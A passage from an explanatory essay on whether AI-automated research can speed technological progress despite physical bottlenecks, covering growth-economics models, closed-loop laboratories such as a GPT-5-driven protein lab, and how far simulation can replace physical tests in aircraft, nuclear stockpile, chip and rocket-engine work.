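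Coey also doubts that parameters from the past 40 years or more will still hold with AI, which may help researchers recombine earlier work and search more efficiently. He suggests adding digital workers to the model as a third kind of input that can grow quickly. The figures he quotes, such as output 4% higher by 2040, come from the slow scenario. "Moore's Law Everywhere" partly addresses his objections, but it only speeds up the old mechanism.

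The blog Bayesian Investor largely accepts the model's equations but disputes its assumptions about the speed of automation. Its author expects robots to match people at general physical work by about 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. He thinks σ will matter much less once people are no longer the bottleneck and things like energy limit growth instead. He also thinks the model would produce similar forecasts if he put in his own dates, which is probably true. The disagreement is then about how soon machines can do physical work, which estimates of σ can't settle.

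In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research sectors whose discoveries help one another, while higher output funds more research. They base their numbers on recent trends in AI. In one simple simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5% of research elsewhere, and growth becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads fast enough.

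The result depends heavily on that condition. Jones and Tonetti also get an explosion once the last weak links are gone, so full automation leads to the same outcome in both models. The models differ on how fast it comes, and their speeds are based on different historical data. One uses seventy years of data from factories, farms and shops, which include a great deal of physical work but almost no modern AI. The other uses recent trends in AI, which include little physical work.

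### Too many researchers at once

In most of these models, research can go arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work on it. The economist Phil Trammell of the research group Epoch AI thinks this is wrong even when machines do all the research. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he notes that two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but a second team that makes the same discovery as the first adds nothing new. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful parts and combine the results.

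Trammell's example is a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. A good enough simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. He calls such tools parallelization technology. In his model, the effective amount of research is the smaller of the research effort available and the effort that researchers can put to use with current tools.

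The broken cable with 1,024 sections shows how quickly the benefit of adding testers can shrink. If each test takes a day, one tester needs ten days to find the break by repeated halving. Three testers can divide the remaining stretch into four parts each day and finish in five days. Finishing in two days takes 31 testers, and finishing in one takes 1,023. The first two extra testers save five days, while the last 992 save one.

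Trammell says AI research has the same difficulty. Some computations can't start until earlier ones finish, and extra computers don't shorten that delay, though faster chips would. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating one another's work. They could share code and results far more easily than people do, but copies of one system tend to have the same biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

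He leaves open whether growth will stay slow, because that depends on how fast the tools for dividing the work improve. If they improve as fast as the number of researchers grows, the limit never matters. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, growth explodes later than the usual models predict. If they improve only fast enough to support steady growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

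Nobody yet knows which case is true. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far they get in a fixed time. Experimenters could then see at what group size extra agents mostly repeat work, and by how much better coordination tools increase that size.

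## The view that machines can also speed up the physical work

The limits in the economists' tables come from holding some part of the work fixed, and in the cycle of trial, adjustment and testing that part is mostly physical. Several writers reply that it won't stay fixed, because very capable machines would design better instruments, run laboratories day and night, and eventually build more laboratories and factories with little human help. If they are right, the physical work would speed up too, though later than the thinking.

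### A century of technology in ten years

The philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse have put numbers on this. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, ask what it would take to fit a hundred years of technological progress, at the pace of the last century, into a decade. They use a standard formula from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

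Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. They set λ to 0.75 because extra researchers partly repeat one another's work, so twice the effort raises the growth rate by only 68%. They set β to 2.4 because people find the easy ideas first. With these values, 4% more research effort each year makes technology grow by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year, which they take as the normal pace. The rest of the calculation goes like this:

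1. For technology to grow ten times faster, research effort must jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5.
2. To keep up that pace while ideas get harder to find, effort must then grow by 40% a year, which is a factor of 29 over ten years.
3. Together these make about 620. If effort rises smoothly instead of jumping at the start, it has to roughly double every year, which makes about 1,000.
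4. Physical experiments and equipment slow things down, so they allow another factor of ten. That makes 10,000.
5. They compare this with how much AI research effort might grow in the decade after AI matches human researchers. In their conservative scenario, AI gets 10,000 times more efficient and has 1,000 times more computing power to run on, so effort grows ten-million-fold.

The expected growth is a thousand times what they need, so the argument looks safe. It depends heavily on step 4, however. To get the factor of ten, they split research effort into thinking, C, and physical work and equipment, P:

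S = C^0.7 × P^0.3

The 0.7 is labour's share of research spending. If P doesn't grow at all, thinking has to increase 80-fold at the start and then grow by 57% a year, for a total increase of about 7,400-fold over the decade. Rounding that up to 10,000 is reasonable. But this formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, the only case in the table of ceilings that has no ceiling. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same laboratories, even unlimited thinking could only raise S by a factor of 3.3, so the thousandfold margin would make no difference. Technology would grow 2.5 times faster at first, and the decade would bring about 18 years of progress.

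In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a more pessimistic model, based on Trammell's point that extra researchers help less and less when experiments have to follow one another. Each tenfold increase in effort adds 2.6 percentage points to the growth rate. Ten million times the effort gives growth of 19.6% a year, about 13 times the normal 1.5% they use there. They concede that the case is no longer clear under this model, especially because it leaves out the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Including that difficulty, with β at 2.4 and effort growing fivefold a year, gives roughly 35 years of progress in the decade, which would still be extraordinary but is about a third of what they expect.

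They think physical work won't hold progress back this much. One reason is that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could supply the century's worth of progress even if medicine stood still. This makes the claim easier to satisfy but less interesting to anyone waiting for a new medicine. Another reason is that AI researchers could be trained purely for research and know many fields at once.

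Their remaining reason matters most for the trial loop. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, they expect abundant thinking to get more out of each experiment. They also expect people, and later robots, to move into running more experiments. Those experiments would need a lot of equipment, which would have to be manufactured.

### Robots that build robots

Forethought, the research group that published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, also published *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which estimates how fast machines could make that equipment and describes three stages.

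In the first, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through their phones and advising them in real time. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and top firms produce about 3 times as much as average ones. If office workers also move into manual jobs, that might double the workforce. Multiplying these gains gives roughly ten times the physical output. This estimate looks too high, because the extra workers would need extra machines and materials, and giving a furnace operator better advice doesn't make the furnace heat steel ten times faster.

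In the second stage, robots replace the workers and start making more robots, along with the factories and machines that robots need. The important number is the doubling time, and Forethought estimates it in two ways:

- **From factories.** American manufacturing each year produces goods worth about half as much as its own buildings and machines. If all of that output went into new buildings and machines, they would double in about two years. Better management by AI might make this two to four times faster.
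- **From wages.** A robot that costs $100,000 and works day and night might do work worth $240,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories that fast would be very expensive, which pushes the estimate up to one or two years. Cheap AI labour in design and management might then halve it.

The main text concludes that the first doublings would take about a year, while the appendix concludes that they would take "a few years". MacAskill and Moorhouse get about two and a half years from an example in which factories need two years to copy themselves and use three quarters of their capacity to do so. The most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years.

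Both of Forethought's methods measure in money, which hides differences in what factories can make. A car plant's output may be worth as much as a set of machine tools, but the plant can't make machine tools without a long and costly conversion, and it can't make copper ore at all. An economy that copies itself has to copy every necessary part, including those that take longest to copy.

The doublings would also get faster as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Suppose it doubles after every three, and the first three doublings take a year each. The next three then take half a year each and the three after that a quarter of a year each, so there are 512 times as many robots after five and a quarter years. If the first three doublings take three years each instead, reaching the same number takes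 almost sixteen years.

The third stage is nanotechnology, with very small machines that copy themselves in days or weeks. The evidence that this is possible comes from biology, where fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. These examples don't show that anyone could design such a machine, or how many trials designing one would take.

More robots would speed up building and much of the work of acquiring materials, and would let laboratories run more tests at once. Forethought also expects that some technologies will have to wait for this stage, because progress in them depends on experiments that need so much physical infrastructure.

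### What limits the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, reaches a similar speed-up for biology without relying on robot factories. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), suggests asking how much being smarter helps with a task, and over what period. He lists five things that limit the benefit:

- **The speed of the outside world.** This is Kelly's point about slow processes, and many experiments also have to follow one another.
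- **Missing data.** Kelly made this point too, and Amodei also uses particle physics as his example.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead, and a far better mind would get only slightly further.
- **Constraints from people.** These include laws, the rules for clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits.
- **Physical laws.** No amount of intelligence can send a signal faster than light.

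Amodei adds that most of these limits become less restrictive over time. An AI that has to wait for animal experiments can work on a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish, and an AI that lacks data can help design an instrument to collect it.

He expects 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, because he thinks a few discoveries drive most of the field. Many of them are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as CRISPR gene editing, new kinds of microscope and genome sequencing. He estimates that there is about one such discovery a year, and that together they account for more than half of all progress. He gives several reasons for thinking that more talent could make them ten times as frequent. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill matters more than luck. Small, poorly funded projects often succeed. Many of the discoveries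 don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time. Some also came late. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool for editing genes.

The CRISPR example is weaker than it sounds, because biologists needed some of those years, and a number of experiments, to find out what CRISPR does in bacteria. The tenfold figure also assumes that the rest of biology keeps up. If these discoveries drive half of progress and become ten times as frequent, while the other half continues at its old pace, overall progress would be 5.5 times faster. Five to ten years would then bring about 27 to 55 years of progress. Amodei says that most other advances follow from the big discoveries, but people still need years to do the work that a new microscope makes possible.

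He doubts that biology could make 100 years of progress in one year, because too many experiments and instruments would have to work the first time. But he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years. The two views are consistent because he thinks every project needs some minimum time for a few unavoidable rounds of testing, but sees no similar limit on how many projects can run at once.

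Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely when drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. Regulators approved the COVID vaccines in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been justified. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, thought him too cautious and doubted anyone could be confident that there was no way to speed up or get around most of his bottlenecks. That doubt is reasonable, but it gives no reason to expect any particular speed.

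### What better machines did for the Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project is the usual historical example of faster equipment, and Yudkowsky and Soares use it too. It aimed to read the order of the 3 billion chemical letters in human DNA. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), the planners told Congress when the project began in 1990 that it would take until the end of 2005 and cost about $3 billion. It finished in April 2003 and cost $2.7 billion (both costs are in 1991 dollars).

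That is only about 20% faster and 10% cheaper than planned, but the planners had surely counted on better methods when they set the date. Sequencing itself beat its targets by much more. The table in the Department of Energy's *Research Goals* gives a target of 500 million finished letters a year at less than 25 cents each. By November 2002 the laboratories were reading more than 1,400 million a year at less than 9 cents each. Reading 3 billion letters would take six years and up to $750 million at the target rate, but just over two years and no more than $270 million at the rate they reached.

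It is harder to say how much of this came from better machines. NHGRI's fact sheet *Human Genome Project* credits the early finish partly to a deliberate focus on developing technology. The researchers kept the same basic method, Sanger sequencing, but greatly improved it. They also concentrated the work in a few large centres to save money, so some of the gain came from organisation and scale. The totals don't separate that part from the gain due to better machines.

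In 2003, after 13 years of work, the sequence covered 92% of the human genome. The machines of the time could not reliably read long repetitive stretches, and researchers took another 19 years to fill the last gaps, finishing in 2022. More machines of the old kind would not have helped much, which supports Amodei's emphasis on new tools. But developing those tools also took years of trial and adjustment.

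A faster instrument also doesn't always speed up the field that uses it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts sequencing, whose cost has fallen by several orders of magnitude, with drug development. Laboratories can now screen possible drugs far faster, yet the inflation-adjusted cost of getting a new drug approved in the United States has roughly doubled every nine years.

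### One cycle of a closed-loop laboratory

Closed-loop laboratories are the most direct test so far of whether machines can take over the physical stages. In these laboratories, software chooses the experiments, machines run them, and the software uses the results to choose the next ones. One of the largest examples connected GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks.

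The goal was to make protein more cheaply without growing living cells. The ingredients are DNA that encodes the protein, an extract from broken-up bacteria that contains the machinery to build it, and a mixture of salts, sugars and other chemicals. The test protein glows green, so the laboratory could measure it with light. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe a cycle that runs roughly like this:

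1. GPT-5 designs a plastic plate with 384 small wells. A plate holds 78 different mixtures, with four copies of each, plus samples for calibration.
2. A program checks that the laboratory can actually make the design, for instance that the volumes fit and the ingredients are in stock.
3. Other software turns the design into instructions for the instruments.
4. People load the ingredients, and machines put 20 millionths of a litre of mixture into each well.
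5. The plates stay at 30 °C, usually for 20 hours.
6. An instrument measures how brightly each well glows, and software converts this into an amount of protein.
7. GPT-5 gets the results, looks for patterns, writes up its conclusions and designs the next plates.

They ran six rounds in six months, using 480 plates to test about 29,500 different mixtures. Further tests brought the total to about 36,000. The best mixture made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and yielded 27% more protein per litre.

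People also changed the experiment between rounds. At first, copies of the same mixture gave results that varied by more than 40%, so people reformulated some of the ingredients. After the third round, they improved the bacterial extract and switched to another version of the DNA. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis software, and the paper that described the previous record. Results jumped in the next round, but nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

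The costs support the same conclusion. A litre of the new mixture cost about $1,280, compared with $1,676 for the old one. Most of that difference came from using less extract and less DNA, and the protocol set those amounts for nearly every mixture. GPT-5 could vary the rest of the recipe, which had to produce more protein from less extract. It showed some judgement there, proposing several of the cheap ingredients that the record-holders' recipe depended on before it had their paper.

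### The laboratory that may have found nothing new

A closed loop also depends on correct interpretation of its results. In 2023 a team in Berkeley, California, reported on the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic powders. Its targets were compounds that computers had predicted to be stable. Software trained on published recipes proposed how to make each one, and robots mixed and heated the ingredients. The system identified each product by X-ray diffraction, and if a recipe failed, it tried another.

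According to Chemistry World, the A-Lab ran 21 experiments a day for 17 days and claimed 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted, a success rate of 71%. That is about 357 experiments, or almost nine for each claimed compound. (Another published version of the results gives 36 compounds out of 57.)

Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then went through the products and found four common faults in the analysis. They concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials, 404 Media reported. One dispute was over what "new" meant. Helix (2026) explains that chemists had made some of the compounds before, and that the A-Lab's team had used "new" to mean only that a compound was missing from its incomplete databases.

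The other dispute, over the X-ray analysis, matters more for the trial loop. X-rays scatter off a powder in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged, and two different compounds can produce very similar patterns. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the work, defended it as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do. But he accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better, as VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reported.

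So the robots could make samples faster than the software could reliably identify them. Misidentifying a sample is worse in a closed loop than in an ordinary laboratory, because the error also affects the choice of the next experiment. Better software may fix this, since the problem was mostly in the analysis. Until then, the number of samples made is a poor measure of discoveries.

### Fewer, faster or more at once

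Reports of closed-loop laboratories often give a single speed-up, which can hide three different kinds of saving. Imagine a search that takes 1,000 tests, each lasting a day, with one test rig:

| Change | Time | Tests to build and supply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 days | 1,000 |
| Fewer: better choices reach the goal in a fifth of the tests | 200 days | 200 |
| Faster: each test takes half a day | 500 days | 1,000 |
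| More at once: 100 tests run together | 10 days | 1,000 |

Only the change in the second row saves materials. If all three savings were multiplied together, the search would take one day, with two batches of 100 tests. But the software would then have only the first batch's results when selecting the second, and it could hardly make such good choices from so little data.

The work with Ginkgo mainly ran more tests at once. It tested about 1,400 mixtures a week, 14 times as many as BASF's catalyst laboratory at its peak, although BASF's tests were much harder to run. Six of the 20-hour waits in a row take five days, but the project took six months. Nearly all the time went on tasks such as preparing ingredients, running plates in turn and improving the process. This supports the view that machines can speed up physical work, because none of these tasks inherently takes anywhere near six months.

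Smith and colleagues didn't measure whether GPT-5 needed fewer tests than a simple way of choosing mixtures, such as picking them at random. That would require running both methods in the same laboratory and comparing how many tests each took to reach the same result. They compared their result with another team's published record instead. They also had a second AI grade GPT-5's designs before testing, but the best mixtures came from designs with both high and low grades, so the grading didn't obviously help.

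Even a proper comparison can sound more or less impressive depending on how researchers report it. In the sugarcane model, the best of 100 blind draws averages 5.2 units and the best of 1,000 averages 7.5. If a system reaches 7.5 in 100 draws, researchers could report that it cut the number of tests tenfold, or that it did 44% better than blind drawing with the same number of tests.

Human Progress' *Self-Driving Labs Are the New AI Asset* claims that one catalyst laboratory learned more in five days than researchers usually do in six months, which is about 36 times faster. The same caution applies here, because the speedup combines better choices with quicker handling and longer hours.

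### What still slows these laboratories

Ginkgo's machines work with samples of a standard shape and size, and the shape can affect the results. The cheapest of the final mixtures made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in small tubes, but only 0.29 in the 384-well plates used for the search, probably because less oxygen gets into the wells. It had the lowest yield of the six best mixtures in those plates, so a search that relied on them alone might have rejected it. The team caught the discrepancy by retesting promising mixtures by hand in tubes.

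A mixture that works for one protein may also fail for others. When Smith and colleagues tried one of their best mixtures on twelve other proteins, a standard laboratory test clearly showed only six, and a more sensitive test detected nine. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the results cover one protein and one production system, and that the laboratory still needed people to handle ingredients and improve the protocols.

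Preparing the ingredients took a long time. To make the extract, the team grew bacteria overnight, grew them again in larger tanks, washed, froze and thawed them, broke them open, and spun out the debris. An outside company made the DNA. GPT-5 also suggested enzymes that might have lowered costs further, but the team left out most of them because nobody sold them. As with osmium at BASF, the idea was good but the obstacle was getting the material. A more capable laboratory might have made the enzymes itself, though that would have meant another project with its own trials.

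Other fields are harder to automate because work on a jet engine or a burst steel tube needs different equipment at every step, whereas a drop of liquid is easy to move around. Human Progress notes that most closed-loop laboratories are custom-built and do experiments that are fairly easy to automate. The survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) finds automated research most credible where a computer can run the experiments and check the results, and less so where the research depends on physical experiments. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think that speeding up science on a large scale may depend on custom-made laboratory robots.

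Someone has to develop and build those robots first, with today's suppliers and factories. Forethought expects that making millions of humanoid robots would take years, even after engineers had perfected one. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the lead time for a new high-tech factory or power plant at one to three years, not counting permits. The fastest case they cite is Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which took ten months to build.

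## When a simulation can stand in for a physical test

A simulation that people can trust removes the need for physical work, along with the materials and equipment it would have used, while more robots and faster instruments only shorten that work.

In August 2026, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories used rockets to drive a truck full of mock nuclear weapons into a barrier. Lee (2026) reports in *The US Is Building a New Truck for Nukes* that this was the second and last full-scale crash test of the new truck. The engineers will use the measurements to build a simulation of many other kinds of crash, so that they don't have to stage them physically.

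A substitution like this works well under four conditions:

1. People know the equations that govern the process.
2. They have measured the quantities that go into the equations, such as the strength of a steel at its working temperature.
3. A computer can work out the necessary detail at a cost they are willing to pay.
4. They have compared the simulation with physical tests of similar cases.

Faster computers help directly only with the third. Better reasoning might find a missing equation, or pick the few tests that would check a model most thoroughly, but it can't supply the measurements. DeBardeleben points out that well-kept old data become more valuable as people simulate more, because the data show where the simulations are reliable.

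The ammonia project had trouble meeting the first two conditions. Haber and Nernst disagreed mainly because the heat data were uncertain. Bosch's engineers could have calculated the stresses in their steel tubes perfectly and still lost both tubes, because nobody knew that hot hydrogen removes carbon from steel, so the calculation would not have included it.

### Why the basic law is not enough

In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind all of chemistry were completely known, and the only difficulty was that the equations were too complicated to solve. He meant the laws of quantum mechanics, and the difficulty remains.

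To describe one electron, a physicist needs a number for every point in space. On a coarse grid with ten points in each of three directions, that is 1,000 numbers. Two electrons affect each other, so describing them takes a number for every pair of positions, or a million numbers. Describing n electrons takes 1,000^n. A single iron atom has 26 electrons, and 1,000^26 is 10^78, not far short of the usual estimates for the number of atoms in the observable universe. Mittasch's catalyst contained many iron atoms, as well as alumina and potassium, so describing it this way would take far more numbers still.

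Chemists therefore use approximations, which are very good for some substances and poor for others. Small errors can matter a lot because a reaction's rate is roughly proportional to

e^(−E/RT)

where E is the energy barrier that the molecules have to cross, T is the absolute temperature and R is a constant. An error of 10 kilojoules per mole in E is only about 3% of the strength of a typical chemical bond. At 450 °C it changes the predicted rate by a factor of 5, and at room temperature by a factor of more than 50. Two similar catalysts may have similar errors, so the ranking can be right even when both rates are wrong. Quantum computers may eventually do some of these calculations much better.

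Airflow poses a similar problem, though it involves no quantum mechanics. Engineers have known the equations since the nineteenth century, but solving them directly for turbulent air means following eddies that range from metres to fractions of a millimetre across. The number of grid points needed grows roughly as Re^(9/4), where Re, the Reynolds number, measures the effect of the flow's momentum relative to that of the air's viscosity. For an airliner at cruising speed, Re is about 50 million, which gives around 2 × 10^17 points. Engineers usually calculate the average flow instead and represent the eddies with a simplified model, whose constants come from experiments.

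In a 2008 talk, *Contributions of CFD to the 787*, Ball, a chief engineer at Boeing, says that in 1980 the company "had the equations, not the hardware". By 2008 it had far better hardware and more advanced equations, but still couldn't solve every problem it was interested in.

### Aircraft wings

Wings at cruising speed meet the four conditions fairly well. The air mostly follows the surface smoothly, engineers know its properties, and each new wing resembles earlier ones that have flown for years. As a result, the simplified turbulence models are often good enough.

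According to Ball, Boeing tested 77 wings in wind tunnels for the 767, which it designed around 1980, and 11 for the 787 about 25 years later. Over the same period, the number of computational fluid dynamics (CFD) simulation runs rose about sixtyfold. In a news release, Boeing (2003) reported more than 50 wing configurations for the 767 and expected no more than a dozen for the 787. The two accounts probably count different things, but both show a drop by a factor of between four and seven.

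Wind-tunnel work fell by less than that. According to another company talk, Boeing (2009), testing to develop the aircraft's outer shape fell by 50%. If both figures are right, each wing that reached a tunnel was tested more than before. This makes sense, since the simulations had already removed the poor designs and the remaining ones were worth testing more closely.

Simulation also didn't replace the later tests. Boeing was using wind tunnels in nine places in five countries. For take-off and landing, when the flaps are out and the airflow is much messier, it used wind tunnels and simulations side by side. It still had to fly the finished aircraft to have it certified. Ball hoped simulation would one day be enough for certification, but he asked when that would be and how to get there. He also wondered where engineers would get their gut feeling if they did less testing.

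A wind tunnel test also only approximates flight. When Boeing developed the 777, its engineers tested models at Reynolds numbers of 3 to 16 million and extrapolated the results to the 40 to 50 million of an airliner at cruise. Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) therefore partly replaced one imperfect model of flight with another that was cheaper and quicker to change.

### Nuclear weapons without explosions

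The United States set off 1,054 nuclear test explosions between 1945 and 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). It has kept its weapons in service since then without another test explosion. A physicist who worked on the last test says in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Divider, 30 years later* that the tests confirmed that scientists could predict how a complete weapon would behave. After 1992, scientists had to rely on their predictions without that confirmation.

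This took a great deal of computing. Webster and Nicholas, writing for Los Alamos, credit the end of testing with a revolution in high-performance computers. It has also taken a great deal of physical work. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes three kinds of experiment that scientists use to check their computer codes, along with the records of the old explosions:

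- Hydrodynamic experiments squeeze a substitute metal so hard that it flows like a liquid.
- Subcritical experiments compress real plutonium with explosives, but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction.
- High-energy-density experiments use lasers and similar machines to reach the temperatures and pressures inside a working weapon.

Simulation has replaced nuclear test explosions, but it requires many smaller tests. The laboratories had done 34 subcritical experiments by August 2025, or about one a year, compared with an average of 22 nuclear explosions a year in the testing era. The agency in charge wants to do three a year by 2030. It asked for $4.2 billion for stockpile research and engineering in fiscal 2026, and its 20-year plan lists 46 investments in facilities.

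Nobody outside the laboratories can say for certain whether this works, because the only complete check would be an explosion. The head of the agency said in 2024 that there was no technical reason to carry one out, and the laboratory directors assess the weapons every year. Their judgements are informed by access to the data, but their programme depends on the answer. The fourth condition gives some reason to believe them, since most of the work has been on keeping weapons close to tested designs. New designs are further from the old data, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some analysts fear new warheads will lead to demands for explosive tests.

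### Chips that pass every check and still fail

Digital chips seem ideal for testing by simulation. Their designers decide what each part should do, so the rules are known exactly, and a computer can run the design before anyone manufactures it. Engineers call this verification. A factory run is expensive and takes months, so they have good reason to get the design right first.

Simulations rarely stand in for a physical test of a new chip. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey by a maker of chip-design software, finds that verification takes about half of project time and that most projects are behind schedule. Only 5% of custom-chip designers in the survey said that the first manufactured version was good enough, down from 14.4% in 2024. The rate had long been around 30%, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, before it fell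 to 24% in one survey and 14% in the next.

The main difficulty in simulating a chip is the number of states it can be in. A circuit with 100 bits of memory has 2^100 possible states, or about 10^30. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need 40 trillion years, and a modern processor has billions of bits. Engineers can prove some properties for all states at once, but for the rest they simulate a sample and hope it includes the cases that matter. The first chip made from a design can also fail for reasons outside its logic, such as heat, timing or the power supply.

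Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* reports that for most of the past 20 years, checking improved about as fast as chips grew more complicated, which kept the success rate fairly steady. The recent fall suggests that checking is no longer keeping up. The exact figure of 5% is somewhat uncertain, because even if all 604 survey participants had worked on custom chips, 5% would be only about 30 people.

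Simulation still replaces many physical trials, even though the rate has fallen. A team that needs three versions of a chip has done only three physical trials for a device with billions of parts. Without simulation, it would have to find nearly every mistake in manufactured chips, and few modern designs would ever work. But the survey shows that people may still need to test the whole device even when their model of each part is nearly perfect.

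### The rocket engine that 2,000 tests cured

The F-1 engine is at the other end of the range. Five of them lifted the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon, and each burned about 2.6 tonnes of kerosene and liquid oxygen a second. The propellants entered through an injector, a metal plate a metre across with many small holes.

Burning at this rate can become unstable. A pressure wave moves back and forth across the chamber, and the fuel burns faster where the pressure is high. If the extra heat arrives in time with the wave, it strengthens the wave, much as well-timed pushes drive a swing higher. The wave can then destroy the engine within moments.

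Oefelein and Yang (1993) collected the test records in *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines*. In 44 tests with full-scale injectors between January 1959 and May 1960, instability arose spontaneously 20 times, with pressure swings well above the average pressure in the chamber. The injector face burned every time. After more failures, the engineers started an all-out programme called Project First in October 1962.

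The engineers needed a test that didn't depend on waiting for a disturbance to occur by chance, so they set off a small bomb, containing less than a gram of powder, inside the running engine. The explosion briefly disturbed the pressure by about 100% of its average. They timed how long the disturbance took to die away, which it would do by itself if the injector was good.

NASA's *Solving Combustion Instability and Saving America's First Trips to the Moon* explains the best-known part of the cure, adding baffles, or dividers, to the injector plate. Project First tried 14 basic hole patterns and 15 baffle layouts at full scale. By September 1966 it had run about 2,000 full-scale tests, or roughly ten a week, out of about 3,200 in the engine's whole development. More than 90% of the project's tests used two closely related hole patterns with the same baffle, which divided the plate into 13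 compartments. Most of the testing therefore went into refining one promising design, as it probably had with BASF's catalyst.

To guide their choices, the engineers also built a flat chamber with transparent walls, so they could watch the burning, and a high-pressure slice of the F-1. Tests on a smaller engine, the H-1, showed that larger fuel holes helped and that no injector was stable without baffles. These experiments narrowed the search, but nobody could calculate whether a given injector would be stable. Nearly thirty years later, Oefelein and Yang still considered the full-scale tests the largest and most reliable source of information for designers.

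### How far engineers can simulate such an engine now

The equations are mostly known, and the third condition is the obstacle. Gatza and Huang (2026), in *Component-Based Reduced-Order Modeling Framework for Rocket Combustion Dynamics in Multi-Injector Configurations*, give the cost of a single detailed simulation in CPU-hours (one processor working for one hour):

| Engine | Detail | Cost of one run |
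|---|---|---|
| Small, with dozens of injectors | Coarse | More than 10 million CPU-hours |
| Small, with dozens of injectors | Fine | More than 1 billion |
| Full-scale, with hundreds of injectors | Fine | More than 10 billion |

A machine with a million processors would need at least 14 months to simulate one run of the full-scale engine. Replacing each of Project First's 2,000 tests with one such simulation would take it 2,300 years. A machine a thousand times more powerful would do the same work in about 2.3 years, less than the four years the engineers took in the 1960s.

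Better methods may help sooner. Gatza and Huang split an engine into a few types of component, such as injectors near the wall, injectors further in, and the nozzle. They run detailed simulations of small pieces, use the results to train a model of each type that needs much less computing, and then connect these models to simulate a whole engine. In a test on a model combustor with seven injectors, the method predicted how the pressure waves changed with the flow and the geometry. This is an advance, but a full engine can have hundreds of injectors. The trained models also inherit most of the errors of the detailed simulations.

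So somebody has to check the detailed simulations against real flames. *Investigation of injector-coupled combustion dynamics in a methane-oxygen combustor* (2024) mentions that Purdue University ran experiments on unstable combustion for more than a decade, partly to provide data for such models. When engineers can simulate an engine like the F-1 in an afternoon, much of their confidence in the result will come from those experiments.

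### Predictors that learn from measurements

A computing system can sometimes learn from examples instead of using equations. It finds patterns in many cases that people have already measured and uses those patterns to predict new cases. This avoids the first and third conditions but makes the other two more demanding, because the measurements have to supply everything the equations would have.

The best-known success is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes that protein chains fold into. AlphaFold 2 learned from roughly 170,000 shapes that experimenters had worked out over about half a century, often with months of work on a single protein. The databases of these shapes grew 300-fold in the 25 years to 2012, according to a review quoted in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016). The program also uses the sequences of related proteins from many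 species, because two links in the chain that tend to change together during evolution are probably close to each other in the folded protein.

AlphaFold's public database holds more than 200 million predicted protein shapes (King, 2026, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*), over a thousand for each measured shape the program learned from. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. When a prediction has a high confidence score, biologists can often skip an experiment that used to take a large part of a doctorate.

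AlphaFold 2's limits come mostly from its data. The experiments mainly recorded single, still shapes, so it normally gives one shape even for a protein that works by moving between several. Some stretches of protein have no fixed shape, and for these the program usually gives a low confidence score, which is useful. It was not built to predict how changing one link affects a protein's stability. Even a correct shape doesn't answer most of a drug designer's questions, such as whether a molecule will reach the right cells and what else it will do there. King adds that people choose the problem a predictor works on, its training data and its measure of success.

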